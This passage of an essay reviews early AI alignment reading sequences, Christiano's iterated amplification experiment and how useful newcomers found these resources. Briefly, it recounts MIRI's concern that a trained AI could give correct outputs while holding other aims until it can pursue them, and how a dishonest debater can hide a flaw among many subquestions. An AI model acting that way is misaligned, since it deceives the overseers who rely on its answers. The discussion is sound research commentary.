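Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computational tasks. In one, a rule shuffles 64 items, and the question is where a given item is after up to 63 shuffles. This question splits easily into smaller ones. For example, one can find where an item is after six shuffles by asking where it is after three, and then where an item starting from that place would be after three more.

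A short program split the questions, and a second model learned to imitate it so that the program didn't have to run every time. No person took part. The researchers compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly, and used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question.

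The experiment showed that the loop can be stable even though the AI learns from a moving target. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that it couldn't show whether people can split up real questions, because they had chosen tasks with known ways of splitting them. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from actual people.

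### Two assumptions

The method assumes that people can split hard questions into easier ones. The obvious objection is that much expertise can't be broken into smaller questions. An experienced doctor may recognize an illness at a glance but be unable to list questions that would lead someone else to the same diagnosis.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the splitting doesn't have to be efficient, so long as it helps at all. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the next AI still has something better to imitate. They also point out that human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies of an AI wouldn't have if it were trained only to answer the question it's given. This is a good reply for questions where splitting helps a little, but it doesn't cover those where splitting doesn't help at all. Christiano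 later accepted that there are limits on what an AI trained this way can do.

The method also assumes that each round of training preserves alignment, so that if the AI in one round is trying to help, the AI that imitates it is too. Ordinary errors are one danger. If an overall answer depended on all 1,000 answers at the bottom, and each were independently right 99% of the time, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99^1000). In the experiment, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, though the AI still learned the tasks. Part five of the sequence includes a post on amplifying reliability.

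MIRI's deeper objection is that training selects an AI for giving the right outputs, and an AI with other aims might give them until it had a chance to pursue those aims. Garrabrant and Demski add that the person, with so many copies available, might use them for a brute-force search and get an answer that only looks good. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI thinks his proposals for giving an AI the right training objective just obscure the core difficulties of alignment. Christiano was not convinced that any such deep difficulty exists. He was optimistic that researchers could catch bad aims by inspecting a model's internals, verifying its behaviour, and training it on cases designed to make it fail. Amplification depends on these separate techniques, which the loop doesn't supply.

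### Where amplification went

By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano had moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center. He answered the newcomer's question under the preface by saying that amplification was still a plausible way to train very capable systems, but that nobody had fully worked it out. He had come to think that the capability of the available models limits how large a tree of questions can usefully get. Such limits led him to a related method, imitative generalization, and then to studying the hardest cases for such methods. Within about three years of the sequence, he had partly moved beyond the agenda it presents.

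Researchers are still working on using AI to help people supervise stronger AI, mostly through debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind team that puts most of its effort in this area into debate experiments, which were unpublished at the time. Shah also compiled *Value Learning*.

Splitting questions also causes a problem in debate, because a dishonest debater can turn an easy question into many hard ones and hide a single flaw among them. If there are 1,000 parts and the opponent can challenge only one, a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. In a newer form of debate, the opponent instead gives a probability for each claim. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but can't because the obfuscation hides the answer from both sides.

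Shah and Farquhar also describe work with human raters, which the 2018 experiment lacked. Evidence gathered by an AI considerably helped people check facts. But when the raters also saw details such as the AI's reasoning and its confidence, they could trust it too much and become less accurate overall. A person in the amplification loop could also trust the AI too much.

### Three kinds of series

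Garrabrant and Demski wrote *Embedded Agency* as a single work, which kept its characters and terms consistent and let the two revise all of it together two years later. It surveys problems they had chosen to work on, and it has dated little because those problems are still open. The drawback for a newcomer is that nearly every topic ends with an unanswered question.

*Iterated Amplification* collects the research agenda of one researcher, Paul Christiano. It describes his method in several ways, so a reader who gets lost in one description can try another, but has to work out which differences between them matter. After the first part, each post should make sense as an answer to a question that earlier posts raised. A research agenda also dates quickly when its author keeps working, and a reader in 2021 could not have learned from the posts that Christiano's views had changed.

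*Value Learning* combines reposts with Shah's connecting narrative. Of the three sequences, it most needs to be read in order, because it builds an argument and then questions the argument's starting point. It also gives newcomers the most practice in judging a research programme, since its editor concludes that the approach named in the title might be unnecessary.

The launch schedule didn't suit a series that depends on being read in order, because the Forum alternated between sequences. Christiano's preface ended with a notice that the next day's post would be Shah's "Future directions for ambitious value learning". Daily readers had to keep two unfinished series in mind at once.

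## How useful readers found the sequences

Daniel Filan ran a survey in June and July 2022 that covered 24 resources, including books, courses, talks and all three launch sequences. Filan hosts AXRP, a podcast of interviews with alignment researchers, and mainly wanted to find out how useful the podcast was. His survey is the closest thing to a measurement of the sequences' usefulness, as nobody seems to have tested what newcomers knew before and after reading them.

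### Filan's survey

Respondents selected every resource they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated the usefulness of each one from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), with 2 for "moderately" and 3 for "very". They also rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 0 (below a 20% chance) to 4 (above 80%), both to a friend entering the field who hadn't read widely and to a professional alignment researcher.

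Filan received background information from 139 people and ratings from 99. Of the 139, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career, 51 spent some of their time on technical alignment problems, and 30 did alignment research for pay. These groups overlap. Filan published roughly the top five scores for each group and an upper limit for everything else, so most of the survey's information about the sequences consists of upper limits.

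| Group and question | *Embedded Agency* | *Value Learning* and *Iterated Amplification* | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: usefulness | 2.5 or less | 2.5 or less | AI Safety Camp, 3.4 |
| People trying to enter the field: usefulness | 2.7 or less | 2.7 or less | AI Safety Camp and MLAB, 3.5 |
| People who spend time on alignment problems: usefulness | 2.6 | 2.6 or less | Conversations with researchers and AI Safety Camp, 3.2 |
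| Professionals: usefulness | 2.5 or less | 2.5 or less | AI Safety Camp, 3.7 |
| Professionals: would recommend to peers | 2.5 | 2.4 or less | Conversations with researchers, 3.7 |
| Professionals: would recommend to newcomers | 2.8 or less | 2.8 or less | AGI Safety Fundamentals, 3.7 |
| People trying to enter the field: would recommend to newcomers | 2.6 or less | 2.6 or less | MLAB, 4.0 (two ratings) |

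(MLAB is the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. AGI Safety Fundamentals is a course of readings and group discussions.)

*Embedded Agency* is the only launch sequence with its own scores, and they come from few people. Filan also published the sum of each resource's ratings. The sequence's ratings sum to 36 and average 2.6, so about 14 people who work on alignment problems rated it. The standard error of that average is 0.3, as it is for the two resources at the top of the same list, so the gap between 2.6 and 3.2 could easily be due to chance.

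The other two sequences might have done nearly as well. *Value Learning* could have averaged 2.5 among all respondents, halfway between moderately and very useful, and still have missed the published list. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made that list with 2.6.

The sequences' highest scores are a better guide to what to recommend. Professionals rated AGI Safety Fundamentals 3.7 as a resource for newcomers, with a standard error of 0.2, and rated no sequence above 2.8. People trying to enter the field also gave the course 3.7, and gave no sequence more than 2.6. A gap of about a point in both groups is harder to put down to luck. One person hoping to move into alignment commented under the results that respondents didn't find many of the Forum's "introductory" resources very useful. That is true, since no sequence averaged 3 in any group, but most of the other resources didn't either.

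A resource can also suit researchers but not newcomers. Professionals rated their likelihood of recommending AXRP at 3.3 for their peers and only 1.9 for newcomers. This disappointed Filan, who had hoped the podcast would help people find their way into unfamiliar research. For *Embedded Agency*, the rating was 2.5 for peers and at most 2.8 for newcomers, so the survey can't show whether it has the same problem.

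Filan warned against firm conclusions, because certain kinds of people answer surveys and some of the questions were vague. Fran invited anyone interested in or working on alignment to respond and asked them to pass the survey on. A newcomer who had tried a sequence, got lost and given up on the field would probably never have seen the survey. Someone who had abandoned a sequence within half an hour couldn't have rated it. Both effects raise the scores, and I expect them to be larger for difficult texts than for videos.

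Filan has since said that the survey doesn't seem to have had much impact. Its main benefit was a better question to ask people in conversation, namely whether they had learned something from a resource, as well as whether they liked it.

### Readers of Value Learning

Most commenters on *Value Learning* already knew the field. The warmest praise came from the LessWrong moderator who curated the closing post. The moderator didn't agree with everything in the series, but wrote that it had clarified a lot of discussion and explained "a perspective that previously seemed foreign to me". Readers would need to already have a perspective of their own to benefit in this way.

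The second part of the series argues against the belief that mathematics forces a superintelligent AI to pursue goals. Another reader had never held that belief, and had always worried instead that even if somebody built a safe AI without goals, other people would still have reasons to build one with them. Shah replied that it was unclear how many people held the belief, but recalled entering the field thinking of it as the main problem. Newcomers who haven't met the belief are in a similar position to this reader, and have to learn about it before they can learn why it is mistaken.

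A reader of the third part asked what success would look like for narrow value learning, and it took several exchanges to get a clear answer. Shah hoped, among other things, that the research would influence how people build advanced AI even if nobody used any particular algorithm from it. Shah suggested that Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding shortest routes, may have influenced the design of the internet in a similar way, even though the internet doesn't run it. The reader mostly understood by the end, after a lot of guessing, but said Shah should have stated these hopes when introducing the topic so that readers knew why to pay attention. Shah agreed, explaining that the hopes had seemed too vague to write up, and planned to add them later.

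That reader knew enough to notice the gap and keep asking. A newcomer might simply have concluded that the topic was unimportant.

The comments could also correct a misreading. One person accused the closing post of sleight of hand. Shah didn't recognize the claim under attack and asked where the post made it. The commenter reread the post, couldn't find the claim, and admitted to having answered "my poor model of what you would say". Shah had hoped people would learn from the series in this way, but here it required some of his own time. In May 2019, three months after the last post, he also answered readers' questions at a session of the AI Safety Reading Group, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019).

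Researchers kept using the series as a reference. Posts from 2020, 2021 and 2024 link to *What is ambitious value learning?*, as does the strategy curriculum published in March 2024 by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. These links show that people still considered the post worth pointing to five years later, though not that anyone found it helpful.

### The 2018 Review

In early 2020, LessWrong published the results of a vote on the best posts of 2018. According to *2018 Review*, 59 of the 430 eligible voters (about 14%) voted on 75 posts. "Embedded Agents", the first illustrated post of *Embedded Agency*, came first. Shah's post on coherence arguments made the top 15 and came fifth among the 20 posts about AI. The top ten AI posts also included a set of questions and answers by another user about Christiano's research agenda.

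Each voter had 500 points to allocate, and strong votes took disproportionately more points than weak ones. One voter used 465 points to give a single post −30. The median post received only 17 votes, and a change of 10 to 15 in its score could move it about ten places, so Shah's exact position means little. First place is more secure, since the organizers thought the posts at the very top were very unlikely to have ended up much lower. The organizers also made two technical mistakes, one of which put some posts at the top of the voting page for half the voting period, but they believed the effects were small.

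The vote is limited as evidence about teaching, less by noise than by what people voted on and who voted. People voted on single posts, which one reviewer regretted, so the results can't show whether a whole sequence works when someone reads it in order. The voters were also people who were still around a year later, so the results leave out anyone who arrived in 2018, found "Embedded Agents" baffling and left.

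One of the organizers also worried that the vote felt like "ranking posts by prestige" instead of by truth or usefulness. The organizer thought the two rankings mostly matched on LessWrong, but pointed to a post by an unpopular author that scored −140, which its content alone was unlikely to explain. If an author's reputation can lower a post's score, it can presumably raise it too, and both Garrabrant and Demski had good reputations there.

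A high rank also doesn't mean that readers accepted the argument. In a review written for the occasion, Shah said it was somewhat sad that the coherence post still seemed important. Shah had expected its argument to be obvious once someone pointed it out, and didn't think the community believed it yet.

### A newcomer who followed the list

The most detailed account from a newcomer appears under the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ. The FAQ's section on getting started lists the three launch sequences and Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) as "great introductory sequences". Ngo's series argues that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is not the subject of any of the launch sequences. A LessWrong reviewer thought Ngo's series was more complete than one rival introduction and more academic than two others, and guessed that it was written for somewhat sceptical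 researchers.

The commenter had become interested in alignment in late 2021. The FAQ was the first clear advice they found, and they took it literally, starting with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top. They came to appreciate the sequence later, but at the time they found it "a confusing introduction to alignment". They also didn't realize for some time there was anything important to read beyond the four series.

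This is, as the commenter said, "just one data point of user testing", but it's worth taking seriously because the problem was partly the order of the list. Ngo's series, the one that explains why anybody should worry, came last. The maintainers could have moved it to the top without writing anything new.

The newcomer's account also contrasts with the 2018 vote. The post that voters ranked first opened the series that confused the newcomer, who found the drawings harder to follow than the text. Established readers evidently liked the format, since the only post to receive no negative votes was another illustrated piece by Demski, "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated".

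The commenter suggested adding the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and MLAB. Another person later said the list was even more outdated, because it had nothing on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and Christiano's work had moved far beyond iterated amplification. Two people replied, agreeing that the section needed updating. One had been meaning to do it for a while, and the other offered to use a replacement paragraph if somebody sent one. In September 2026 the FAQ still listed the same four sequences.

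A longer reading list might not have been enough to help readers tell the field's different strands apart. One reader commented on *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* that they couldn't have done so before reading it, despite having got through several books and many talks and articles on alignment.

### Courses

Ngo, who wrote the fourth sequence, compiled the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course that professionals in Filan's survey rated highest for newcomers. Ngo intended the material in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* for people with a wide range of backgrounds, who could read it alone or in a discussion group. An old copy is now marked obsolete and directs readers to the 2023 version. A course's next intake gives someone a deadline for revising the reading list, but the Forum's FAQ never had such a deadline.

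Ngo assigned only part of *AGI Safety from First Principles*. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, the core reading for the first week includes just its opening sections, which take an estimated 20 minutes to read. Three short pieces by other people bring the week's total to 80 minutes. None of the launch sequences introduces a newcomer to four authors so quickly, but the newcomer misses the long connected argument that *Value Learning* was designed to provide.

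The organizer of one round of the course thought that much of its value came from accountability, which got participants to do the reading, and from the people they met. One person who had worked through the readings felt able to put new facts in context and more confident about asking questions, but found some weeks too specialized for an overview and wished they had arranged stronger accountability. Filan's respondents rated the course as a whole, so their scores don't separate the value of a better reading list from the value of having to discuss it on a fixed day.

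Later courses have also taught in groups. Participants in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* spend 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Each session combines two to three hours of reading and writing with a two-hour online discussion among about eight people, led by an AI safety expert. BlueDot Impact also looks for promising participants and introduces them to employers. Its group courses are free. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) runs for eight weeks in small groups with experienced teaching assistants, and sets no work outside the meetings. It also provides a self-paced introduction to machine learning, which Shah had expected readers of *Value Learning* to know already.

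A programme that runs eight-week courses through local groups reported a completion rate of 63% and an average satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10. There are no comparable figures for the sequences, but a free series of posts would probably have a lower completion rate because readers have no group meetings to attend.

### Newer introductions

Shah has since helped make another introduction, *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (Vika and Shah, 2025), a set of recorded talks and exercises from Google DeepMind that takes 75 minutes in total. It covers the evidence that AI is becoming very capable, the ways an AI might come to plan towards a goal nobody intended, and what the team is doing about it. Unlike *Value Learning*, it comes with a workbook. But 75 minutes is too short to bring anyone close to the frontier of research, which is what Shah had wanted the first half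 of *Value Learning* to do.

Other people still see a need for a long series. *[Intro to AI Alignment] 0. Overview and Foundations* (2025) opened one in December 2025 because its author believed that "no adequate technical introduction exists". The author argued that existing introductions, such as the DeepMind course, describe problems and proposed solutions without giving readers enough understanding to judge whether the solutions would work, and that they tend to present the problems separately. The author, who had worked on alignment for three and a half years, assumed almost no background and suggested a short video for readers who knew nothing about how current AI works.

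This is close to what the launch sequences set out to do. The new series also has some of their limitations. It gives one researcher's understanding of the problem and explicitly doesn't survey what others believe, and after the first two posts it was due to continue at about one a month. The word "Advanced" had appeared in the title by 2 January, when Towards Keeperhood (2026), in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn* discussed the values an AI might pick up in training.
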